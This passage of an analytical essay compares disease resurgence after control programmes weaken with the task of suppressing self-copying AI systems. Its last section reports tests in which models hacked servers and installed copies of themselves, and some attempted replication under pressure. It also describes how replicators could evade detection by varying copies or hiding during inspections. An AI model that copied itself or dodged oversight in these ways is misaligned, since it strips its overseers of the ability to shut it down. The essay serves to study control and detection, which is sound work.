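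| Sleeping sickness, western Boffa | 0.7% infected, 2013 | Screening | At least 3 years | About 2 years | Over 2 years | One case in the district in 2023 |
| Malaria, India | 49,151 cases, 1961 | Spraying in cleared areas, then part of the DDT supply | 15 years | 26 months | About 12 years | Still 2.1 million cases in 1992 |
| Tuberculosis, New York | About 1,300 cases, 1978 | Clinics and follow-up of patients | 14 years | 9 years | About 14 years | Back to the 1978 level by 2000, after costs of over $1 billion |
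| Sleeping sickness, all Africa | 4,435 cases, 1964 | Mobile screening | 34 years | 11 years | Up to 33 years | Under 1,000 cases in 2018 |
| Yaws | Perhaps 2.5 million cases, 1964 | Mass surveys and treatment | Unknown | Unknown | About 14 years | Incomplete |

Generation time explains much of this order. With an Rc of 1.5, the doubling time is 1.7 times the generation time, or a little over three months for malaria, with a generation of 60 days, and 29 months for sleeping sickness, with a generation of about 17 months. The doubling times in Sri Lanka and western Boffa, where control measures lapsed over a whole area at about the same time, are fairly close to these values. Those in the two slowest rows are longer than generation time alone would require, because Africa's total combines countries with and without screening, and New York's combines cases from recent transmission with cases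 from old latent infections.

The effect of R0 on the speed of resurgence is harder to see in the table. R0 should have made resurgence in Garki by far the fastest, but the seasons determined its speed there. R0 has a clearer effect on how common the disease becomes. Half the people in Garki and Unguja carried the parasite again, whereas Sri Lanka's registered cases came to about 5% of the population.

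The size of the reservoir determines how many doublings the disease needs to return. Garki needed about four and Sri Lanka nearly fifteen. If a programme cuts the reservoir to a tenth before it relaxes, the disease needs 3.3 more doublings, which take about 16 months at Sri Lanka's speed and more than six years at Boffa's. That is a modest delay for malaria campaigns, given how hard the last infections are to find, but the effort is much more worthwhile for sleeping sickness.

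Surveillance affects how long the growth continues, and a long delay matters less when cases grow slowly. Cases doubled about twelve times over five years in Sri Lanka, about six times over twelve years in India, and only one and a half times over fourteen years in New York. New York reacted more slowly than Sri Lanka, but its cases had only tripled by then, while Sri Lanka's had multiplied by thousands.

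### Loss of suppression and loss of surveillance

Programmes tend to lose suppression (spraying and treatment) and surveillance within a few years of each other, which makes it hard to tell which loss brought the disease back. Colombia's records can help separate the two because its malaria service counted both the houses it sprayed and the blood samples it tested. *La campaña de erradicación de la malaria en Colombia, 1959-1979* (Padilla-Rodríguez, Olivera and colleagues, 2022) takes these figures from the health ministry's archives.

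| Year | House sprayings | Blood tests | Cases | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2,359,000 | 509,920 | 8,426 | 1.7% |
| 1965 | 744,002 | 488,366 | 18,240 | 3.7% |
| 1968 | 916,892 | 857,439 | 27,286 | 3.2% |
| 1979 | 714,348 | 399,478 | 60,738 | 15.2% |

Spraying fell first, and by 1968 it was down by about 60%, while testing had increased by two-thirds and cases had tripled. Some of the rise in cases must come from the extra testing, because the share of positive tests only doubled. From 1968 to 1979 spraying fell by a further fifth, but testing fell by more than half. Cases doubled again and the share of positive tests rose nearly fivefold.

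If staff in 1979 had tested as many people as in 1968 and found the same share positive, they would have recorded about 130,000 cases, not 60,738. The real number was probably between the two, since a service with fewer tests uses them on the people most likely to be ill. Most of Colombia's deterioration therefore came after surveillance shrank, although the country had never interrupted transmission. Padilla-Rodríguez and colleagues blame financial problems that made the work irregular. Cases per 1,000 people at risk had been above their 1960 level every year since 1961, although Cohen and colleagues date the resurgence from 1976.

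In Sri Lanka and India, too, the end of spraying first let malaria grow, and weak surveillance then allowed small outbreaks to become epidemics. The order was the same in Mauritius. According to a WHO report cited by Tatarsky and colleagues, certification in 1973 "was certainly responsible for a relaxation in case detection activities". But the number of mosquitoes indoors had already risen steeply by 1972, before certification, even though teams were still treating breeding sites across the island.

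Surveillance can sometimes hold a disease down after suppression lapses. In Armenia it did so for thirty years, but at Garki, where researchers tested people every ten weeks, malaria still came back within a year. Surveillance worked in Armenia because R0 was lower and staff treated the few infections they found before mosquitoes could spread them. Garki had far too many infections and mosquitoes for that.

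The teams that looked for patients with yaws and sleeping sickness also treated them, so governments that disbanded the teams lost suppression and surveillance at the same time. This arrangement is the most dangerous because reported cases fall just as actual cases start to rise. New York kept more of its surveillance, since hospitals went on reporting cases throughout. The damage there came from losing the staff who made sure patients finished their treatment.

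### Why programmes relax

Cohen and colleagues describe an "out of sight, out of mind" paradox, in which a successful programme makes its disease less visible and so puts its own budget at risk. Keusch and colleagues report that malaria lost its prominence after WHO gave up eradication in 1969, and that AIDS overshadowed it from the 1980s. By their figures, foreign governments paid for most malaria control between 1975 and 1994. They gave about $364 million over those twenty years, or some $18 million a year worldwide.

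Donors' rules can have the same effect even when nobody becomes complacent. The Global Fund gives priority to poor countries with many cases, which is a sensible way to save lives, but a country that succeeds then loses priority. In 2014 the fund paid 42% of Sri Lanka's malaria budget, and its support was already declining. *An Investment Case to Prevent the Reintroduction of Malaria in Sri Lanka* (Shretta, Baral and colleagues, 2017) warned of a "severe funding cliff" when the grant ended in 2018. Sri Lanka was still free of local malaria in 2026, so either the government found the money or the programme could manage with less.

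Short-term budgets are a problem even when donors remain committed. Until 2012 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign against polio, planned its spending over short periods, often a single year, based on what it expected donors to give. *Polio health economics* links the chronic funding gaps that followed to the initiative's later switch to multi-year plans.

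Some programmes relax under a fixed rule, as the malaria programmes of the 1960s did when they reached WHO's thresholds. Critics of the polio campaign proposed a similar rule in 2006. According to *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*, they wanted to merge parts of the campaign into ordinary vaccination services as soon as the world had 500 cases a year or fewer. About one in 200 wild poliovirus infections in people without immunity causes paralysis, according to Thompson and Kalkowska (2020) in *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019*, so 500 paralysed children would mean at least 100,000 infections. Merging services can work if vaccination stays high, but the number of visible cases is a poor guide to when to do it.

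The public also becomes less committed to disease control. In French Guiana, people seem to have lost confidence in house spraying because cockroaches had become resistant to the insecticide. They could see the cockroaches but had no way to see the malaria cases that spraying prevented.

### What it costs to stay near zero

The cost per case rises sharply as a disease disappears, even if the programme becomes cheaper. *Eliminating malaria and preventing its reintroduction* gives figures for Mauritius. In 1948–49 the island spent $5.75 per person a year and 105 people in 1,000 caught malaria, or about $55 per case. In 1960–61 it spent $2.99 per person. By 1963 incidence had fallen to 0.04 per 1,000, which at that level of spending is about $75,000 per case. In 2008 screening arriving passengers cost $0.70 per inhabitant and found about nine infections a year, at roughly $100,000 each.

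*Advocating for malaria elimination* points out that cost per life saved, a common measure for setting health priorities, rises as a programme approaches its goal. Finding the last infections also requires more sensitive and more expensive methods.

Cost per case averted is easy to misuse. *The economics of malaria control and elimination* (Shretta, Avanceña and Hatefi, 2016) reports that polio had caused 27 cases that year and that finishing eradication would cost about $0.5 billion a year, in effect "$18 million per case averted". This divides the spending by the cases that occurred despite it. The cases averted are those that would have occurred without the spending, and nobody can count them. Some Nigerian states briefly stopped vaccinating in 2003, which gave an indication of what the spending prevents. The eradication initiative had to spend $220 million on the resulting outbreak.

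WHO's Expert Committee on Malaria estimated in 1961 that a well-run consolidation phase costs 65% to 75% as much per year as the attack phase. WHO has more recently advised keeping the budget after elimination at least as high as it was just before (cited in Nasir and colleagues). Mauritius has spent less than this since its second elimination, at about half the campaign's cost per person.

Whether such spending is worthwhile depends on how likely the disease is to return without it. For Sri Lanka, Shretta, Baral and colleagues compared the $11.9 million spent on prevention in 2015 with an estimated $169 million for a resurgence, and reported a return of 13 to 1. They assumed that the government would stop all prevention and that an epidemic like that of 1997 to 2002 would certainly follow. The paper gives the $169 million as the cost for 2015 in one place and for 2015 to 2020 in another.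 A single year seems more likely, because the estimated cost of extra diagnosis matches a year with about 265,000 cases, the number in 1999. In that case, the paper compares the worst year of an epidemic with an ordinary year of prevention. If the $169 million covers all six years, the epidemic would cost only twice as much as prevention, which would cost $84 million over the same period.

On the more favourable reading, prevention pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an epidemic by more than 7 percentage points (11.9 / 169). Shretta, Baral and colleagues also tested a chance of 2%, at which the expected loss is only $3.4 million a year and prevention would not pay. They took the 2% from Cohen and colleagues' count of 75 resurgences over 70 years in 61 countries. It is a yearly average for countries that had at least one resurgence, and it includes years of intensive spraying,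 so it is a very poor guide to the risk in a country that stops all prevention. Sri Lanka cut back spraying in 1954 and again in 1963, and malaria rose both times, so 7% looks easy to exceed unless changes in housing have greatly altered conditions on the island.

A single measure can be much harder to justify than the whole programme. Tatarsky and colleagues estimate that passenger screening in Mauritius lowers the yearly risk of local transmission by 1.7 to 7.5 percentage points, and think the lower figure more likely. The campaign of 1982 to 1988 cost about $31 per person in total. If every local transmission led to another such campaign, screening would save between $0.53 and $2.30 per person a year, compared with its cost of $0.70. Most local transmission would not lead to a campaign, so screening probably costs more than it saves in programme spending. A government may still want it,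 because this calculation leaves out illness and deaths. Tatarsky and colleagues suggest that countries decide openly how much risk they will accept, as they do when they set rules to keep out plant pests.

Published estimates of the benefits vary too much to settle the matter. Shretta, Avanceña and Hatefi found ten cost-benefit studies of malaria control or elimination, with benefits ranging from 0.57 to about 146 times the costs. The only study in which costs exceeded benefits, on colonial Zambia, had the highest quality score, nine out of ten against an average of 4.8. *Malaria elimination transmission and costing in the Asia-Pacific* estimates the benefit of averting 123 million cases at almost $90 billion, but the excess cost of the 845 million additional cases that would follow a collapse of control at $7 billion. The first figure includes lost work and early deaths, whereas the second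 presumably covers little more than treatment.

Guinea worm is a parasitic disease that a long campaign has brought close to eradication. Whether finishing the campaign costs less than controlling the disease indefinitely depends on how many years of control are counted, according to *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*. A finance minister planning for five years and one planning for fifty can reach opposite conclusions from the same figures.

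### Services that continue without visible disease

Governments can keep paying for protection against diseases that have become rare. Many countries, for example, still vaccinate most children against diphtheria and measles. Cohen and colleagues want malaria programmes to work the same way, with routine activities and long-term budgets that do not depend on the number of cases.

Vaccination programmes probably work partly because they follow births. New children need the same doses every year, so a health ministry can plan the work and judge it by the share of children it reaches. A malaria programme judged by the share of houses sprayed or fevers tested would have a similar target, which would still seem worth meeting as cases fell.

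Vaccination also withstands interruptions better than house spraying. One successful dose of polio vaccine appears to protect a person from paralysis for life, so a year of poor coverage leaves one group of children unprotected. Spraying has to be renewed, so if funding stops for a year, everybody is exposed. But vaccination can lapse for the same reasons as malaria control. Parents who have never seen a disease may refuse the vaccine. Equatorial Guinea had its first polio case since 1999 after a drop in routine vaccination.

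Mauritius has come closest to running malaria prevention as a routine service. Staff account for 90% of the cost, and the government pays nearly all of it. About 200 people work almost entirely on malaria. Sri Lanka spends 83% of its prevention budget on staff. Permanent salaries are harder to cut in a single year than an order for insecticide, but they are also the kind of cost a donor with a five-year project is least able to take on.

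### Cases chosen for their endings

Searching for the word "resurgence" misses programmes that relaxed without consequences, because few people write articles about a disease that stayed away. Such programmes usually come to light by accident. Fiji found only three yaws cases in the twenty years after its campaign, and New York halved its tuberculosis budget a second time while cases kept falling.

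The 91% figure therefore does not show how often malaria returns after a programme weakens. That also depends on how many programmes weakened without a resurgence. Of the 99 countries that Smith and colleagues list as having tried to eliminate malaria, 40 had a later resurgence and 59 did not. If 36 of the 40 had weakened their programmes first, in line with the 91%, the risk would depend on how many of the other 59 had also weakened theirs.

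| Share of the 59 that also weakened their programmes | Resurgence after weakening | Resurgence without weakening |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 of 66 (55%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| 90% | 36 of 89 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Weakening a programme makes a resurgence more than four times as likely in the first row but makes no difference in the second. Nobody has counted the true share, and it may be high, since most of the countries that eliminated malaria later stopped general spraying.

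A fair estimate of how often diseases return would include every occasion on which a disease had fallen by a fixed amount, such as 90%, and the programme then lost a measured part of its spraying, treatment or case-finding. Researchers would follow each place for the same number of years, whether or not the disease returned, and compare places with a similar R0. They would also need places where the programme continued unchanged, because malaria returned to South Korea without any obvious lapse in the country's own programme.

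A few studies avoid the problem because researchers chose the place before they knew the outcome. At Garki they had untreated villages for comparison, and on Lihir they kept surveying after the mass treatment for yaws. In both places the disease came back. These studies are good evidence that relaxing control where R0 is still high allows a disease to return, but there are too few to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

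Researchers could use the aid cuts of 2025 to study resurgence better. They could record now what each programme lost, then count the resurgences in ten years. But at least 21 countries cancelled or reduced activities such as surveillance, so the places most at risk may also have the poorest records.

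## What the record implies for self-copying AI systems

Nobody has yet had to suppress a population of AI replicators, which are AI systems that can copy themselves to other computers and obtain the resources to keep running there. There is therefore no record of what happens when such an effort declines, but some researchers expect that one will be needed. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, may soon be able to pay for their own operation without human help. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested that within a year AI might hijack the whole internet with "a persistent botnet" (a lasting network of hijacked devices).

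In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that they expect small models could be ready to spread across cheap household devices within months. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes their advice to make systems harder to infect but also to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay". In disease-programme terms, they expect control rather than eradication. Someone would have to keep finding and shutting down copies indefinitely. Human agencies could do this, as could trusted AI systems that search faster than people.

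### What the tests have measured

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023. METR (2024) described how rogue agents might multiply and acquire resources, and thought that authorities probably could not shut down groups of agents hidden on scattered machines. It still gave low priority to a specific test threshold for replication and preferred to measure general autonomy. At the time, no model could complete every step of copying itself.

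RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, breaks self-replication into parts. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues used it to test whether models could obtain money and computing power, steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), start a copy on a new computer and keep it running there. They concluded that the five models they tested posed no credible threat of replicating, but passed many components and were improving rapidly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. That score counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts works, so a model with a 7% chance of success per attempt can score above 50%. To replicate, a model must also complete all the steps in sequence, and ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 35% of the time.

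Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, tested hacking and self-copying together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into a second computer and start a working copy of an AI model there, and counted how often it succeeded.

| Model | Released | Working copies, among runs where the model did not refuse |
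|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, a model that anyone can download. The 81% therefore applies only to Opus 4.6's own attacks, and the copies it installed would attack the next computer only as well as Qwen does. When the researchers let a larger Qwen model copy itself from machine to machine, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third. In a separate run, the small Qwen model in the table passed through three further machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human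 help after the first instruction.

The target computers were easy to attack because each had a deliberate weakness and no defences, and the agents knew its address. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the agents to do worse in a company with even moderate monitoring. Finding real machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough is probably the main obstacle, as Air and colleagues acknowledge, and they did not test whether the agents could do it.

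Zhou and Freeman tested whether replicators could do without powerful machines. They linked 15 Android television boxes, which cost $55 each, and ran a mid-sized model across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or about 34,000 a day, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the work. In another experiment, a stronger model, GLM-5.2, spread a small model to all eight computers of a test network in four runs out of five, and to seven in the fifth. The researchers left out the break-in because earlier work had covered it, and they did not show a replicator spreading through real homes.

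Official assessments are more cautious, partly because they lag behind the research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, found that current systems could not combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, called the evidence on replication speculative and conflicting. It based this on RepliBench and one other study from 2025, in which a model copied itself in 70% of attempts after researchers had given it access to the target. It does not cover the results from Palisade or Anthropic.

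### Has anyone found replicators outside a test?

There is no public evidence of a self-sustaining population of AI replicators. O'Reilly said in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had used locally run language models to spread malware in the wild. The October review found no demonstration of sustained replication without human help under realistic conditions.

A replicator must try to copy itself as well as be able to. Air and colleagues cite the UK institute's finding that success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that no model attempted replication spontaneously. But they also cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had the means. A criminal could also launch a replicator deliberately, so a first outbreak could happen even if no model tried spontaneously.

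The lack of reports of unauthorised AI copies is weaker evidence than it looks, as it was for yaws in the Philippines, because nobody publishes a routine count. Even a company that keeps full records can overlook an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had affected outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent, which missed some of the relevant ones. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It had taken seven months to detect an event that its own systems had recorded in full. A replicator on somebody else's computer would leave its owner far fewer clues.

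### Malware after takedowns

Ordinary malware has copied itself between computers for decades, and police and companies have repeatedly suppressed it. Three well-known cases show different things surviving.

| Network | What defenders took | What survived | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | The channel that controlled it | Millions of infected computers | Nearly a million still infected after six years |
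| Emotet, January 2021 | Several hundred servers | Some operators, the software and allied criminal networks | Back after ten months, at about a twelfth of its old size by March 2022 |
| Lumma, May 2025 | About 2,300 web domains | The developer, the software and the customers | Near its usual level within about two months |

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. It infected millions of machines whose owners had not installed the patch. A coalition of companies and internet authorities then took over the web addresses its makers could use to send it orders. The makers abandoned the worm, but the infections remained. Researchers at Delft University of Technology who studied it six years later found that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. They suspected that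 some internet providers did not think it was worth removing a worm that could no longer receive orders.

The Emotet malware spread by email, and its operators sold access to the computers it infected. In January 2021 police in eight countries seized its servers, and that April they used its own update system to delete it from infected machines. The deletion worked, but in November another criminal network, TrickBot, began installing a new version. In disease-control terms this was an importation, a reintroduction from outside. By March 2022 the security firm Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, compared with the 1.6 million that the US Justice Department reported for the ten months before the takedown.

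The Lumma malware stole passwords, and its developer rented it to other criminals. Microsoft found 394,000 infected computers in the two months before the company and several governments acted against Lumma in May 2025. They seized or blocked the web addresses that Lumma depended on, but did not arrest the people who ran it. The security firm Trend Micro reported that the number of accounts under attack was close to its usual level again in June and July.

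These recoveries do not give a doubling time that would apply to AI. People rebuilt Emotet and Lumma, and the speed depended on how much money and organisation those people had left. A replicator that could rebuild itself would not need them. Conficker is closer to a disease because its copies spread on their own, and it shows how long infections can last when nobody has a strong reason to clear them.

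### The disease quantities in machine terms

| Disease | AI replicators | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time | Copying time: the average interval between the start of a copy and the start of the copies it makes | About 50 minutes on undefended test servers; perhaps days on household devices |
| Rc | Working copies that each copy makes before someone shuts it down | Nobody has measured it outside a test |
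| Reservoir | Stored, dormant or undetected copies | Anyone can download some suitable models |
| Importation | Newly released models, and people who launch replicators on purpose | More capable models appear every few months |

The copying time has to include the time spent finding the next machine. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy, but their agents already knew where to go. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator, also from Palisade, in which copies of Opus 4.6 reached 13,000 in twelve hours, doubling every 53 minutes. Its makers call this an upper limit because it assumes an endless supply of easy targets. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in days. If either estimate is roughly right, AI replicators would resurge far faster than malaria did in Sri Lanka, where doubling took months.

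Rc depends on how many attempts a copy can make before it is shut down and how many succeed. At the 6% success rate of the third step in the Qwen chain, a copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself. That rate excludes runs in which the model refused, and if refusals count as failures, it falls to 1.4% and a copy needs about 70 attempts. At an hour each, 70 attempts take three days, while companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 figure that Air and colleagues cite. That would put Rc above 1 even for a weak model if it could find 70 undefended and suitable computers, but in a real network it usually could not. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that even a slow network could keep growing if each device infected enough others, which means Rc would have to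 be above 1.

Malaria's R0 in a given place usually stays much the same for decades, but R0 for AI replicators could change within months. Success rates in one family of models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. If policing held Rc at 0.8 and a new model then doubled the success rate, Rc would rise to 1.6 with the same budget and staff. Better-secured computers could lower R0 just as quickly.

The reservoir of stored copies might last indefinitely. A dormant vivax parasite usually leaves the liver or dies within a year or so, but a file on a disk stays the same. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine. Police could shut down every running copy and still leave files that could restart one. However, a copy restored after five years would be an old model facing newer defences, so its Rc might be below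 1.

*Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent could copy only its instructions and files, which are small, and use a model that runs elsewhere. Such an agent would be easier to hide than one that copied its model too, but easier to stop if it depended on a company that could close its account.

As an illustration of what these quantities imply for the timing of surveillance, suppose that ten copies escape notice, the copying time is seven days and Rc is 1.5. The growth formula used for malaria then gives a doubling time of about 12 days, and the number of new copies per week reaches 100,000 after about 160 days.

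| Time until the next review | New copies per week by then |
|---|---|
| One week | 15 |
| One month | About 57 |
| Three months | About 1,950 |
| Six months | About 379,000 |
| One year | 15 billion, which is impossible |

With a yearly review, the copies could spread to every suitable computer long before the next inspection. A review every three months would come in time only if it could detect an outbreak of about 2,000 copies. If those copies were hidden among ten million suitable machines, inspectors would have to check about 15,000 machines at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one copy.

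The result is as sensitive to the inputs as it was for malaria. With an Rc of 1.1, copies double every 51 days and take nearly two years to reach 100,000 a week, so a yearly review would have a fair chance of catching the growth in time. With an Rc of 1.5 and a copying time of one day, they reach 100,000 a week in 23 days.

### Advantages for the police

Computing power is scarce. The Qwen models that replicated in the Palisade tests need specialised chips, which few computers on the internet have. The models are also large, and O'Reilly points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous. Household devices are far more numerous but very weak. Kimwolf, a criminal botnet, took over about two million of them. Zhou and Freeman calculate that this many devices could run 133,000 copies of a mid-sized model, with the combined power of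 about 40 of the Nvidia H100 chips used in data centres. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, does not consider running a small model on cheap televisions a security crisis. He saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work.

Disease control has no equivalent of central shutdown. A cloud company can switch off every machine a customer rents, an AI company can cut off an account, and police used a central channel to delete the Emotet malware from machines they never visited. But these methods do not work against a replicator that carries its own weights and runs on hijacked devices, or against one running on servers in countries that do not cooperate.

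Internet providers offer an intermediate point of control. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian report on Anthropic's research, states that isolating infected networks cleared 92% of the Mirai botnet, which ran on household devices, in 14 days. The 92% comes from a trial with 220 customers of a single provider. Well over half of the infections also disappeared among customers the provider did not isolate, because Mirai does not survive a restart. The figure can still be used for a rough calculation. If 8% of copies remain after 14 days of steady removal, the average copy lasts about five and a half days. A replicator that makes one working copy every seven days would then have an Rc of 0.8 and die out. If providers stopped isolating customers and the average copy lasted three weeks, Rc would be 3.

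A software repair keeps protecting a computer against a weakness after the repair team has gone, so repairs lower R0, as better houses did for malaria. A company can also send one repair to millions of computers in a day. But when the Conficker worm appeared, a repair was already available for the flaw it exploited, and many cheap devices never receive updates. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an AI worm that worked out a separate attack for each machine it met on a test network. Repairing one weakness can stop a conventional worm that depends on it, but an AI worm may find another weakness to exploit.

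### Advantages for the replicators

Every copy of an AI model has the same abilities as the original, so the millionth could attack as well as the first. Exact copying also helps the police, because identical files are easy to recognise. Self-copying systems would gain most if their copies looked different but stayed equally capable. In the Palisade tests, agents set up each copy slightly differently without being told to, which would make the copies harder to recognise.

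Unlike a parasite, an AI replicator could plan to avoid detection, perhaps by staying inactive during an inspection or running only when a computer is idle. The symptomless carriers who kept sleeping sickness going are a mild version of this problem, because they did not change their behaviour in response to the mobile teams. Current models may not be good at hiding for long. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR study of four AI companies, reports the main finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust against active shutdown.

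Policing would also select for copies that escape detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector recognises all but 100 of 100,000 copies, and that police shut down every copy it recognises. The remaining 100 would need ten doublings to replace the losses, or about four months at the speed of the worked example. The detector would find nothing during those months, so officials would believe they had succeeded completely. This would combine the problems seen in New York, where incomplete treatment left behind the tuberculosis bacteria that drugs could not kill, and in the Congo, where reported cases of sleeping sickness fell while infections rose.

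Self-copying agents can improve without chance mutations, because each generation can pass on what it learns. Zhou and Freeman had each generation leave notes for the next about what had worked and what had failed. In the Russian report, such notes raised one small model's success rate at setting up copies from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones, in a test where nobody was trying to stop the agents. Against active police, notes could also record which methods had led to a shutdown, though a shut-down copy may have no chance to write them.

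As with malaria outbreaks, a team of fixed size may hold Rc below 1 while there are few copies but lose control once there are many. Early detection would then matter more than total spending.

### Would automated police suffer budget fatigue?

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, told The Guardian that the world is quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, also worries that there may be no single place to shut it down. O'Reilly thinks the copies would be large enough to notice, and The Decoder notes that AI agents can also help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks the likelihood of autonomous spread is unknown. Ladish and O'Reilly disagree about whether anyone could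 detect and stop the copies, but the people running disease programmes often knew how to find and stop infections, and the programmes failed because people stopped paying for the work or doing it.

Automation would remove some causes of that failure, such as staff retiring, moving to another disease or forgetting what a rare case looks like. Once an AI system has been built to search computers for copies, each additional search is cheap. At an assumed one cent per machine, checking ten million machines every week would cost about $5 million a year. A government could overlook such a sum for a long time, so the programme would be more likely to survive periods when it finds no copies.

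The cost of searching for self-copying AI systems, per copy found, would rise as copies became rare. If the search cost $5 million a year and found ten copies, each would cost $500,000. A finance ministry could make the same argument against the search that it could make against screening millions of Congolese villagers. The detector would also need constant updating, because one trained on last year's replicators may miss this year's. That work would need funding even in years when the detector had found nothing.

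The Conficker clean-up points to another weakness. Defenders knew which networks contained infected machines, but removal depended on providers and owners who had little to gain from it. Automated police would need legal authority to enter or disconnect other people's machines, and owners would object more strongly the longer they went without hearing of a replicator. Similarly, few people in eastern Guinea came to be tested for sleeping sickness once it no longer seemed serious.

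Attention has already shifted away from AI replication, though not because anyone succeeded in controlling it. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards. The company reclassified it as only a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer decides whether the company releases a model. Both companies may have good reasons, since METR also preferred to test more general abilities. But they made these changes while success rates in replication tests were rising steeply.

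An automated police force might also cause outbreaks, since it would consist of many agents with wide access and instructions to stop other agents. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of the same model worked on one software project with incompatible goals and used self-replicating malware against one another. The owners of an automated police force would therefore have to monitor it too.

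An automated search can fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's did when it missed the January incident. Operators could guard against this by hiding harmless test copies on computers whose owners have agreed to take part and measuring how many the search finds. Sri Lanka's second malaria campaign checked its laboratories through a national quality-control system for a similar reason. The test would also help with the budget, because a service that finds 95% of the planted copies can report that result in a year with no real ones. If the share fell to 60%, funders would learn that protection was failing before any replicator had spread.
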